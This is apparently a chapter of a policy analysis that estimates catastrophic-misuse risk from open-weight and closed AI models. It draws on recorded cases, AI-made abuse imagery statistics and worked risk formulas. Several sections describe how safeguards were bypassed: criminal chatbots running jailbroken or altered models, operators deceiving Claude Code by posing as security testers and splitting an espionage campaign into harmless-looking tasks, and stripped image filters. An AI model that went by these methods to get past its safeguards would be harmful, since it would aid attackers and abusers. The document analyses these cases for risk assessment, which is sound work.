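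Amodei therefore wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He thinks the tests should determine whether open models pose more risk, and that they would have to apply worldwide, including in China. Testing can show what a model can do and whether its safeguards still work after the model is altered. Testing alone can't settle whether defenders or attackers gain more, because that also depends on how quickly hospitals update their software and how long a vaccine takes to make.

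Neither side wants a ban. They disagree about whether to require developers to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, or to wait for evidence of harm before imposing restrictions. Amodei has the better argument when the risk is catastrophic misuse of weights that nobody can recall.

### Counting the benefits to defenders

Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 after the July break-in is a real example of the letter's claim about defenders. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this meant submitting real attack commands to a model. It first tried closed models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

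Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

One investigation can't show how much open weights help defenders in general. Hugging Face has hardware and expertise that a hospital would lack, and the model helped it after the break-in. Anthropic could also have prevented the problem by giving vetted investigators a version with fewer restrictions, although the data would then have left Hugging Face's machines. The benefit of a release is what it gives defenders beyond the access they could otherwise get. NTIA defines marginal benefits this way and uses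 the same baseline for marginal risks.

A risk estimate should include benefits to defenders if they change the chance or severity of the catastrophe in question. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of success without a release and 7% with it. If defenders use the released model to fix flaws, and the fixes cut every attacker's chance by a fifth, the 7% falls to 5.6%, and the release adds 0.6 percentage points instead of two. If the fixes cut that chance by more than about 29%, the release lowers the risk.

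But if vetted access to a closed model would have let the same defenders cut the chance by a tenth, the baseline is 4.5%, and the release adds 1.1 points. Timing also matters. Tse and colleagues treat defenders' gains as part of society's resilience, and say a release lowers overall risk only if defences improve faster than open models do and faster than attackers get hold of those models.

Other benefits belong in the release decision that follows the risk estimate. Cheaper software, more competition and better tools for neglected languages are good reasons to release a model, but they don't make an epidemic less likely. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is an incomplete guide to release decisions because it includes no way to weigh such benefits against the risk. Someone still has to judge how much added risk the benefits are worth.

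Some benefits of a release have to be divided between the risk estimate and the decision whether to release. If open weights speed up vaccine research, the lives this would save in an engineered epidemic lower the expected deaths in the risk estimate, while the lives it saves from ordinary diseases count in the decision. Counting all of these lives in both would make the release look better than it is.

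## Checking the estimate against recorded misuse of language models

Nobody can yet test the final figure in an estimate of catastrophic misuse, because there is no recorded case of anyone using a language model to cause mass death. But an analyst can test some of the assumptions behind it, such as that serious attackers will move to open weights or that bans stop most projects, against the lesser crimes of hackers, fraudsters and propagandists since 2023. It helps to know what the model contributed in each case, and whether attackers who used a closed model could have got the same help from an open-weight one, or the reverse.

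### Criminal chatbots and malware

Criminals were selling chatbots without safeguards by the summer of 2023. The developer of WormGPT, the first well-known one, used the open model GPT-J to avoid the restrictions on tools such as ChatGPT, according to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*. WormGPT shut down, but other sellers took over the name.

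The security firm Cato Networks later identified the models behind two of these successors, both advertised on the criminal site BreachForums. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that one, advertised in October 2024, ran on Mixtral, whose weights the French company Mistral had published in December 2023. The other, from February 2025, ran on Grok, the model behind xAI's chatbot. Its seller apparently left Grok unaltered and relied on instructions to ignore its guardrails.

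Criminals used these tools for phishing emails, malicious code and hacking tutorials, so a closed model could serve this market too. But xAI could close the account behind the Grok version, while Mistral could not withdraw Mixtral. This may explain why sellers usually build such chatbots from open models, a practice reported by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) mentions Xanthorox AI, which appeared on criminal forums in early 2025 and was designed to run on private servers, where no AI company would see what customers asked.

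Some malware sends requests to a language model while running. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described a program called LameHug that attackers had emailed to government officials. LameHug used Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to generate commands for collecting information from the infected computer. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. Although Qwen's weights were public, LameHug reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so the attackers still depended on a company that could have cut off their access. The commands were also simple enough that a closed model would probably have supplied them if the attackers had hidden their purpose.

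A month later the security firm ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, on the attacker's own hardware. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype. The prototype shows that such an attack is feasible, but it doesn't belong in a count of misuse. De Gregorio cites DeepSeek R1's score of more than 90% on a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge. High test scores don't belong in the count either, because they are evidence about the added chance d, not about what anyone has done with the model.

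### CopyCop's own Llama models

CopyCop is a Russian propaganda network that runs fake news websites. In early 2024 it was already using language models to plagiarise, translate and slant articles from real newspapers, according to *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale*, by the security company Recorded Future. The company's later report, *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), counted more than 300 new sites that year and concluded that the operators were very likely running altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 themselves instead of relying on Western AI services.

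No single piece of evidence for this is conclusive. Recorded Future believes that John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow, very likely operates the sites. In January 2025 he complained that Western models were too biased to spread Russian news, and mentioned using an uncensored Llama. In a French television interview he showed code that calls a program for running models locally. Some of the network's articles still contained leftover comments from the model's output, one of which gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. The Llama version that Recorded Future suspects has a cutoff of March 2023, which is close, and models often get their cutoff wrong. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have also reported that Russian military intelligence paid for Dougan's servers.

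A closed model could easily have rewritten the articles, but running its own model freed CopyCop from monitoring and bans and meant it could retrain the model on Russian state media. Dougan said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles for the retraining. The move seems to have lowered the quality of the network's output. Recorded Future thinks removing refusals may have made the model worse at following instructions, which would explain why CopyCop published several of the model's confused replies as news. The suspected model's small size, 8 billion weights, may also have contributed.

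The volume of AI text is also a poor measure of the harm. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. The others published rewritten news. The stories that did spread relied on fake interviews, deepfakes and friendly influencers.

### Chinese military research on Llama

In 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's main research academy, described ChatBIT, a tool they had built from Meta's Llama 2. They designed it to gather intelligence and support operational decisions, according to a Reuters report that Dawn published as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). Two researchers at a state aviation company had used Llama 2 to develop airborne electronic warfare strategies, and another paper described the use of Llama 2 in policing. Meta's terms forbid military use,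 but RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that such terms are hard to enforce once a model is public.

It is unclear how much the army gained. ChatBIT's developers adapted the model with only 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called a drop in the ocean. They reported that ChatBIT beat some models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put it into service. Meta has an interest in playing the case down, but Reuters couldn't confirm ChatBIT's abilities either.

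An American closed model would not have suited these researchers, because they would have had to send military data to a foreign company that could read it and refuse to help. But Chinese companies were also publishing weights by 2024, and without Llama the researchers would probably have built much the same tool from one of their models. The case is therefore weak evidence that Meta's release added to the risk.

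### The espionage campaign that used Claude

The most detailed public account of AI misuse concerns a closed model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company considers Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

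The operators connected Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs, to widely available security tools. They claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked on breaking into a system for one to four hours, and a person reviewed its work for two to ten minutes.

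Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. This figure measures the labour the group saved, so it can't be used for d, which is how much more likely each attack was to succeed. Nobody knows how many of the intrusions would have succeeded without Claude. Saving labour increases the number of attempts, A. If staff time had been the group's only limit, doing 10–20% of the work would have let the same people run five to ten times as many operations. The real saving was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes invented results and the operators had to check everything. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

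Claude's refusal training did not stop the group, but monitoring eventually did. Anthropic detected the sustained activity and, over the next ten days, banned accounts as it identified them. Some intrusions had already succeeded, though the safeguards may have prevented others. An analyst who had assumed a leak-through share near zero for state hackers should therefore raise it.

The group could have downloaded DeepSeek R1 or Qwen and worked unobserved, but it used an American company's service and risked detection. A likely reason is that open models were then six to ten months behind at hacking, according to the UK AI Security Institute's tests. This supports the earlier assumption that attackers choose the model that helps them most, even if it has some safeguards. The case doesn't show how common that choice is, because a group that chose open weights would not appear in Anthropic's data.

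In August 2025 Anthropic had reported three other serious misuses of Claude: a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and the sale of AI-written ransomware by a criminal with only basic coding skills.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes many closed-model cases besides the biological research described earlier. They range from surveillance to weapons software and are linked to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. CyberScoop highlights an operation in which Chinese undergraduates produced tools for exploiting security flaws.

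In one case, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used AI agents to monitor whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild any malware that was detected. Anthropic warns that attackers working this way could get past new defences faster than defenders can build them.

Another set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding ransoms. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. They also stole companies' keys for paid AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

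Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The models' stronger safeguards may have prevented it, but attackers may also have had less access to these models or hidden their activity better.

Public information about open weights in 2026 is more about how they are supplied than how they are used. In September, a company was selling browser access to an altered GLM-5.3, but what its customers did with it is unknown. The groups described earlier that run their own models on hijacked cloud servers are closer to a case of misuse. They need weights, and the easiest way to get them is to download an open model.

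### Why closed-model cases are easier to find

Closed models may account for more of these cases partly because their misuse is easier to trace. A company that runs a closed model and gets a tip about one attack can review everything the same account did. Anthropic admits that it sees only the use of Claude, and nobody has a comparable view of downloaded models. De Gregorio points out that people who use these models can avoid having their activity recorded and can switch off watermarks, the hidden signals that identify AI output. An investigator who finds a phishing email often can't tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

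Most of the open-weight cases became known because the people involved sought attention or made mistakes. The sellers of criminal chatbots advertised, ChatBIT's developers published a paper, and Dougan gave interviews. Someone who ran an altered model at home and told nobody would not be exposed in these ways. The known cases therefore underrepresent the careful attackers who matter most for an estimate of catastrophic misuse.

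Reports on closed models have biases of their own. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are not typical, because it picked the most notable and novel ones. Anthropic also publishes far more about misuse than some of its competitors, which could make Claude look more popular with attackers than it is. Criminal sellers can also hide a closed model behind their own brand, as one did with Grok until Cato Networks identified it.

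Better detection can look like growing danger. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, which Anthropic had banned for misuse in hacking. This subset of banned accounts was chosen because Anthropic knew enough about what their users had done. The share that posed a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed. But it would explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. That seems a large improvement for six months, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

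Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. An open-weight model may be good enough for much of the preparatory work, so many people could be doing it unobserved.

### Correcting the count

Suppose an analyst finds 20 cases of closed-model misuse and five of open-weight misuse in a year. If investigators detect half of all closed-model cases, the estimated total is 20 / 0.5 = 40. If they detect only 5% of open-weight cases, the estimated total is 5 / 0.05 = 100. Closed models then account for 80% of the recorded cases but 29% of the estimated 140.

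These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the second detection rate. In the table, the closed total stays at 40 and only that rate changes.

| Share of open-weight cases detected | Implied open-weight cases | Open-weight share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 20% |
| 20% | 25 | 38% |
| 12.5% | 40 | 50% |
| 5% | 100 | 71% |
| 1% | 500 | 93% |

An analyst who already believes that open weights are dangerous can get almost any answer by choosing a low enough detection rate. One way to estimate the rate is to compare two independent lists of cases. If the police know of five cases, a security firm knows of four, and one case is on both lists, then the police found one of the firm's four. This suggests that the police detect about a quarter of all cases and that there are about 20 in total. With only one shared case, this is a very rough guess. The estimated total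 will also be too low if the police and the firm share tips, or if both miss the same careful users.

Chance also matters when counts are small. Someone who records five cases could easily have recorded two or ten in an equally dangerous year. Even if the 5% detection rate were exactly right, a 95% interval for the number of open-weight cases would run from about 30 to 230.

The corrected totals still don't show how much misuse an open release causes. If 80 of the 100 people using open weights would have used a closed model instead, with the same success, the release added only 20 cases. The cases must also be comparable. One state campaign against government agencies is more informative about catastrophic risk than a hundred phishing chatbots. The totals also can't be compared directly if an analyst counts banned accounts for closed models and whole campaigns for open ones.

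### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

The same correction does not apply to catastrophes, because people would notice an engineered epidemic or the collapse of a power grid. Investigators might never learn that the attackers had used a model, or which one, but we can still be fairly confident that the recorded number, zero, is right.

Three years without a catastrophe is good evidence against very high estimates. If attackers with AI caused an average of one catastrophe a year, the chance of three years without any would be only 5%. But that chance is 97% at 0.01 catastrophes a year and 99.7% at 0.001, so the record hardly helps us choose between these estimates. If each catastrophe killed 2.5 million people, the two estimates would imply 25,000 and 2,500 expected deaths a year.

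The models available during most of those years were also much weaker than current ones. A fair test of an estimate uses the values of d that applied at the time. If those values give almost no added catastrophes for 2023 and 2024, the clean record fits the estimate but does little to confirm it.

Attempts are more common than successes, so they provide a better test. Righetti's assumed rates come to about 0.65 attempts a year to make a virus, or 13 over 20 years if the number of trained people had stayed the same. An analyst could compare this with police and court records, allowing for undiscovered attempts. Evidence of 100 attempts would suggest that his value of A is too low, but finding none would be harder to interpret, since someone who gives up after a few weeks may leave no trace.

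Some terrorism researchers think A will stay low because terrorists prefer simple, reliable weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that guns and bombs accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the last decade. Few members of terrorist groups are scientists, and a failed experiment wastes scarce money and can expose the whole group to the police. Recorded uses of AI fit this pattern. Indian investigators reportedly say that the main accused in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and a closed model, ChatGPT, to learn about making a rocket, a familiar kind of weapon.

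A shortage of models can't explain the lack of more ambitious attacks either. Hugging Face hosted almost 369,000 text-generation models in May 2026. Many are weak or nearly identical, but any terrorist group that wanted a model outside a company's control could have downloaded one.

This is a good argument against assuming that terrorists will rush to use whatever a model makes possible. It works less well for the rare people who want to kill as many as possible and don't care about political support. CSIS gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that included scientists and sought biological weapons. We can learn little about groups like this from statistics about typical attacks, and a single successful attack could kill more people than decades of bombings. Terrorists' preference for easy methods also protects people only while biological weapons remain hard to make.

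Hackers have been much less cautious than terrorists about using AI. Less than a year after disclosing the espionage campaign, Anthropic reported the same approach among every class of hacker it had investigated, including lone individuals. Terrorists' caution is therefore a poor reason to expect few AI-assisted attacks on power grids or hospitals, because the attackers may be states or criminals who already use these tools.

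## Checking it against open image generators and abuse imagery

Investigators often can't tell which language model an attacker used, but the misuse of image generators has left more evidence. Since 2022, people have downloaded capable image models and openly shared altered versions. Some have used them to make sexual images of children, or of adults who had not consented. This is the clearest case so far of harm after a developer released weights whose safeguards anyone could remove. It is a good test of the estimate's assumptions about the years after a release, but a poor guide to how often anyone will cause mass death.

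### Stable Diffusion and its optional filter

By mid-2022 OpenAI and Google had both built models that turn a written description into a convincing picture. OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 only through its own service. Google kept its model, Imagen, private after an audit of the database used to train it found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, according to Fortune (2023). The database came from LAION, a non-profit that collects links to images on the web. That August, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a similar model also trained on LAION's data. Google's decision had therefore delayed public access to such models by a few months at most.

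Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blocked generated images it classified as sexual. The filter was separate from the weights, so people could run the model on their own computers without it, and Stability AI couldn't know who did. Fake images had existed before, but *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a review of research on the harm, calls open image models a "significant step-change" because people without technical expertise could misuse them too.

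*Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) described the result ten months after the release. People working on open models had made adult content look increasingly real, and others were using the same models to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The report predicted that images indistinguishable from photographs would soon be common. That has largely come true, and Casper and colleagues write that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making CSAM.

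### Abuse imagery in the training data

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search of that list for child sexual abuse imagery. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known material, and used other software to find possible abuse images that the databases didn't contain. The researchers did not view the material. A Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

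404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the search found 3,226 suspected images and that outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. That is about one suspected image for every 1.5 million links. Thiel thought these images probably influenced what the models produced, particularly where the same victim appeared repeatedly. But he cautioned that they did not necessarily add much, because a model can combine separate things it has learned from legal images.

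A developer that removes every illegal image may therefore still release a model that can make new ones. This fits the evidence from language models that filtering works when it removes a whole field but fails when it targets something narrow. To filter an image model that broadly, the developer would also have to leave out a lot of legal material, which would make the model less useful to adults with lawful purposes.

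### Altered models of real people

People who alter language models mostly want to remove refusals. Those who alter image models also add things, such as the likeness of a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted such versions on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site popular with makers of image models. For ethical reasons, they generated no images themselves. On Civitai they collected all 34,439 models that creators had tagged "Celebrity", a label that almost always meant a realistic likeness of a real person. People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some depicted people who were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

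Hawkins and colleagues checked the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight model from Black Forest Labs. They found 2,083 meant to depict real people, and 96% of these depicted women. New uploads to Civitai's "Celebrity" category jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Adapting a model to a new person could take as little as 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

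Only 2,804 people had uploaded the models in the "Celebrity" category, so there were about 5,300 downloads per uploader. One person had uploaded 975 models. The uploaders didn't do it for the money, since tips for the whole category came to roughly $1,500. This is good evidence for setting sᵣ, the share of added risk that survives release, close to 1 even for novices, because a few thousand volunteers were enough to supply everyone else.

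The numbers of models and downloads don't measure abuse, though, since someone can use one model to make any number of images or none. Creators tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" and far fewer as nude, but Civitai's rules gave them a reason not to advertise sexual uses. Hawkins and colleagues counted only public models, not those that people share in private groups.

### Counting images of abuse

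The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child abuse imagery and works to get it removed, noticed the first AI-made examples in spring 2023. It identified more than 20,000 suspected images that year. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together. Subtracting the 2025 figures and the 13 videos from 2024 leaves about 7,000 still images for 2024. The figures for the first half of 2026 cover only still images and come from Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

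| Realistic AI-made imagery that IWF found | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not counted here |

IWF (2026) announced finding more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The comparison is correct, but the rise looks steeper because the number of still images had fallen by about a third in 2025. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 80% higher than in 2024.

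IWF's analysts believe some people switched from still images to videos in 2025. Several developers released open-weight video models that year, and the analysts saw offenders start using them immediately. The timing suggests that open releases contributed to the rise in videos, and IWF says they may have. It also warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. More searching might explain a doubling, but it could hardly explain a 260-fold increase by itself, unless the analysts found a few very large collections.

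AI-made images were only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images IWF recorded in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The true share is probably higher, because the best fakes now look like ordinary photographs. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* explains that analysts count an image as AI-made only if its source or metadata suggests it is, so they probably miss more of these images as the models improve.

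Reports from victims have also increased. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these fakes may come from ordinary editing software. None of these counts shows which model an offender used, so we can't use them to estimate how much abuse would have happened without open weights.

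### Filtering, hosting rules and new laws

LAION withdrew its dataset when Thiel published his findings, and released a cleaned version eight months later. The cleaned data can help only with models trained afterwards, so Thiel also wanted companies to stop distributing the older ones. His team had called Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early, lightly filtered version, the most popular model for explicit imagery. Runway ML took it down in August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

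Taking down Stable Diffusion 1.5 had little lasting effect on access. When Hawkins and colleagues checked Hugging Face around January 2025, people were downloading it more than three million times a month. Most of those downloads were presumably for lawful uses, but anyone who wanted the lightly filtered version could still get it.

Hosting sites' rules made more difference where the sites actively enforced them. Civitai prohibits photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there that were meant to produce them. Civitai had also joined other AI companies in commitments, organised by the non-profit Thorn, to prevent abuse imagery of children. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such imagery and removing five to ten models a month.

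Civitai's rules on images of adults were much laxer. They banned sexual pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so uploaders only had to keep the sample pictures non-sexual. Hugging Face's policy forbade depicting people without their consent, but Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 such models there, about 4% of the Hugging Face models they checked, compared with 18% on Civitai. Differences between the sites' users and the way the researchers chose the models may explain part of that gap.

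As with altered language models, removing image models from a hosting site probably deters mostly people who are just curious. For catastrophic misuse, rules on hosting would matter mainly for attackers who could neither alter a model themselves nor find a less public source.

Governments have begun to legislate against the models themselves. In February 2025 the British government proposed making it a crime to create, adapt, possess or supply an AI model designed to produce abuse imagery of children, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Free Press Journal reports that adapting or distributing such a model is now illegal in Britain and that developing one can bring up to five years in prison. Some European Union member states still have not outlawed AI-made abuse imagery of children.

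It is too early to say whether the British law works. The IWF's count of still images rose in the first half of 2026, but it covers material from around the world, so it can't be used to isolate the effect of one country's law. In the estimate, a law like this would mainly lower the number of attempts, A, by deterring people or letting police arrest them before they do more harm. Such a law would be less useful against someone planning mass murder, who already risks a far longer sentence.

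### Grok and the closed route

In January 2026 people used Grok, xAI's closed model, to make sexualised images of real people. They didn't need access to any model's weights, because the safeguards on xAI's own service were too weak to stop them. An analyst who had set the leak-through share, s, near zero for every closed image model would have been badly wrong about Grok. Hawkins and colleagues write that such images are often harder to make with closed models because of output filters, but that depends on the company keeping effective filters switched on.

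Closed services can be worse than open weights for casual abuse. Someone who would never install an image model may type a request into an app that is already on their phone. The number of attempts depends partly on how convenient the service is, and a company with millions of users can raise that number quickly.

xAI could respond by restricting access, which Stability AI could not do for copies of Stable Diffusion on other people's computers. Other companies had influence over xAI too. An NBC News report that *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites describes a letter according to which Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. Nobody has comparable influence over a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

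Measuring the restriction's effect would require counting the abusive images made with Grok before and after it, and those the same people then made elsewhere. Suppose a restriction cuts the number made through a service from 1,000 a day to 100, but people who lose access make 300 a day with downloaded models. The company could accurately report a 90% fall, but the total would have fallen by only 60%. Casual users are the least likely to switch, so restricting a closed service probably does more to prevent image abuse than to prevent serious attacks.

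### How much carries over to catastrophic misuse

Losing control over a model can lead to both image abuse and catastrophic misuse, but most of the other terms in the estimate differ greatly between the two.

| Term | Evidence from image abuse | Use in an estimate of catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (A) | Many people try, and more try when it gets easier | A reason to let A rise with access, but no help with its size |
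| Added chance (d) | Close to 1 for people without artistic skill | None |
| Leak-through share (s) | High on a service with weak safeguards | A warning against assuming that closed means safe |
| Share that survives release (sᵣ) | Close to 1 | Strong for filters and refusals, weaker for missing knowledge |
| Release lag (L) | A few months in 2022 | One more short lag, from a different field |
| Theft rate (h) | None, because developers published the weights | None |

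The biggest difference is in d. An image generator produces the abuse imagery itself, whereas a language model that helps with a biological weapon produces only advice. Someone must still make the pathogen. NTIA's *Public Safety* notes that this takes expertise and laboratory equipment, and that information may not be the highest barrier. An offender with an image model needs neither the expertise nor the equipment.

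Suppose that 100,000 people a year want to make abusive images, and that a downloaded model raises each person's chance of success by 90 percentage points. With sᵣ at 1, the model adds 90,000 successful offenders a year. For viruses, Righetti's figure is 0.6 attempts a year by science graduates, and the laboratory trial implied an added chance of about 0.06 percentage points for models from 2025. With sᵣ still at 1, the model adds 0.00036 epidemics a year, or about one every 2,800 years. Newer models could raise that figure a great deal, but the spread of abuse imagery is not evidence that they have.

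Imperfect safeguards also affect image abuse and weapons projects differently. Each abusive image is a separate harm, so a filter that blocks 90% of requests can prevent up to 90% of the images. But a weapons project succeeds or fails as a whole, so a filter with the same block rate might stop it completely or hardly affect it. Even a well-measured value of s from an image service therefore can't simply be copied into an estimate for biological weapons.

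Because so many people misuse image models, evidence of the harm also appears quickly. IWF analysts saw the first AI-made abuse images within about a year of Stable Diffusion's release. Victims had already been harmed by then, but hosting sites and governments could still respond while the models were improving. Catastrophic misuse may not be preceded by smaller cases to learn from.

The evidence on sᵣ carries over best. People ran image generators without the optional filter, altered the weights and shared the results, and withdrawing the original model did not undo any of this. Refusal training in language models has failed in the same way. It is less clear that people would restore dangerous knowledge that a developer had left out, since far fewer people want that knowledge than want images of a celebrity.

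Even so, a model can later gain abilities that were left out of its original training data. NTIA quotes a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about Evo, an open model for designing biological sequences. According to the comment, less than a month after Evo's release someone had trained it further on data about the protein shells of a type of virus that infects people. The example shows that specialists with suitable data can quickly add biological capabilities, too, to a published model. It doesn't show that anyone could have made a weapon, and this type of virus isn't known to cause disease.

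Open image generators are a closer comparison for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A working attack program is a file, like an abusive image, and one skilled person can make it for thousands of others to use. However, the attacker still needs a vulnerable target, and defenders can fix the flaw, a remedy that victims of fake images don't have. The most likely parallel would be a crime wave using altered models. An attack that shuts down a power grid for weeks takes more planning and access, so the image precedent is much less useful for estimating how often one would succeed.

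## A worked estimate: when release, theft or safeguards decide the total

Recorded misuse is weak evidence of how often a catastrophe will happen, but an analyst can still work out which route to a model adds most to the risk. The example below covers one closed model, one group of attackers and a period of three years. All the inputs are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The group makes 100 serious attempts a year (A). Unrestricted use of the model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.04 percentage points (d = 0.0004), so a year of it adds 100 × 0.0004 = 0.04 expected catastrophes, or one every 25 years. The developer's safeguards let through a tenth of this added risk (s = 0.1), so a year under the developer's control adds 0.004 expected catastrophes.

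A and d affect the total only through their product. Two attempts a year, each with an added chance of 2 percentage points, would give the same 0.04.

### Early release, late release and none

Suppose that nobody steals the weights, but that some company publishes an equally capable open-weight model after six months. The developer's control then matters for half a year, and two and a half uncontrolled years follow. The formula from earlier, which counts controlled years at the rate s and uncontrolled years in full, gives

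0.04 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 2.5) = 0.04 × 2.55 = 0.102.

That is roughly a 10% chance of at least one catastrophe. The closed model accounts for only 0.002 of it. If the open-weight model arrives after 24 months instead, the total is

0.04 × (0.1 × 2 + 1) = 0.04 × 1.2 = 0.048.

If no such model appears within the three years, it is

0.04 × (0.1 × 3) = 0.012.

Each month of delay replaces a month of unrestricted use with one of safeguarded use, which lowers the total by 0.003. Four months of delay therefore lower the total by as much as the closed model adds over the three years.

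These figures assume that no protection survives release, but some might if the developer of the open model had filtered dangerous material out of its training data. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, guesses that filtering or removing virology knowledge could cut the risk to a half or a third, though no one has shown that filtering works this well in a leading model. A reduction of that size in the uncontrolled years would lower the six-month total from 0.102 to 0.052 or 0.035. Halving the risk would lower the total nearly as much as delaying the release by another 18 months.

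### Adding theft

Now suppose that nobody releases a comparable model, but that thieves steal the weights and publish them at a rate h of 0.05 a year. The expected time under control is

(1 − e^(−0.05 × 3)) / 0.05 = 2.786 years,

which leaves 0.214 uncontrolled years, or about 11 weeks. This averages over the 86% chance of no theft and the 14% chance of one that leaves, on average, about a year and a half of unrestricted use. The total is

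0.04 × (0.1 × 2.786 + 0.214) = 0.0197,

or about 0.020. Without theft it was 0.012, so theft adds 0.0077, which is 39% of the new total.

For theft to do as much damage as a release after 24 months, the theft rate would have to be about 0.29 a year, or a 25% chance each year. To match a release after six months, it would have to be about 2 a year, or an 86% chance each year. Early release does more damage than theft because it is nearly certain to happen in this scenario and leaves the weights uncontrolled for most of the period.

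With a release after six months and the same 5% theft rate, theft adds only 0.0002. An analyst who added the 0.0077 from the previous case would overstate theft's contribution by a factor of almost forty.

Even 39% is a high estimate for theft, because it assumes that every thief publishes the weights. In the earlier example of what thieves do, only one theft in 20 ended in publication. At that rate, h for this group falls to 0.0025 a year, and theft adds 0.0004, or about 3% of the total.

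### Changing the safeguards

The table repeats the calculation with weaker and stronger safeguards. Its figures are expected added catastrophes over the three years.

| Leak-through share (s) | Open equivalent after 6 months | Open equivalent after 24 months | No open equivalent, theft at 0.05 a year | No open equivalent, no theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.080 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
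| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

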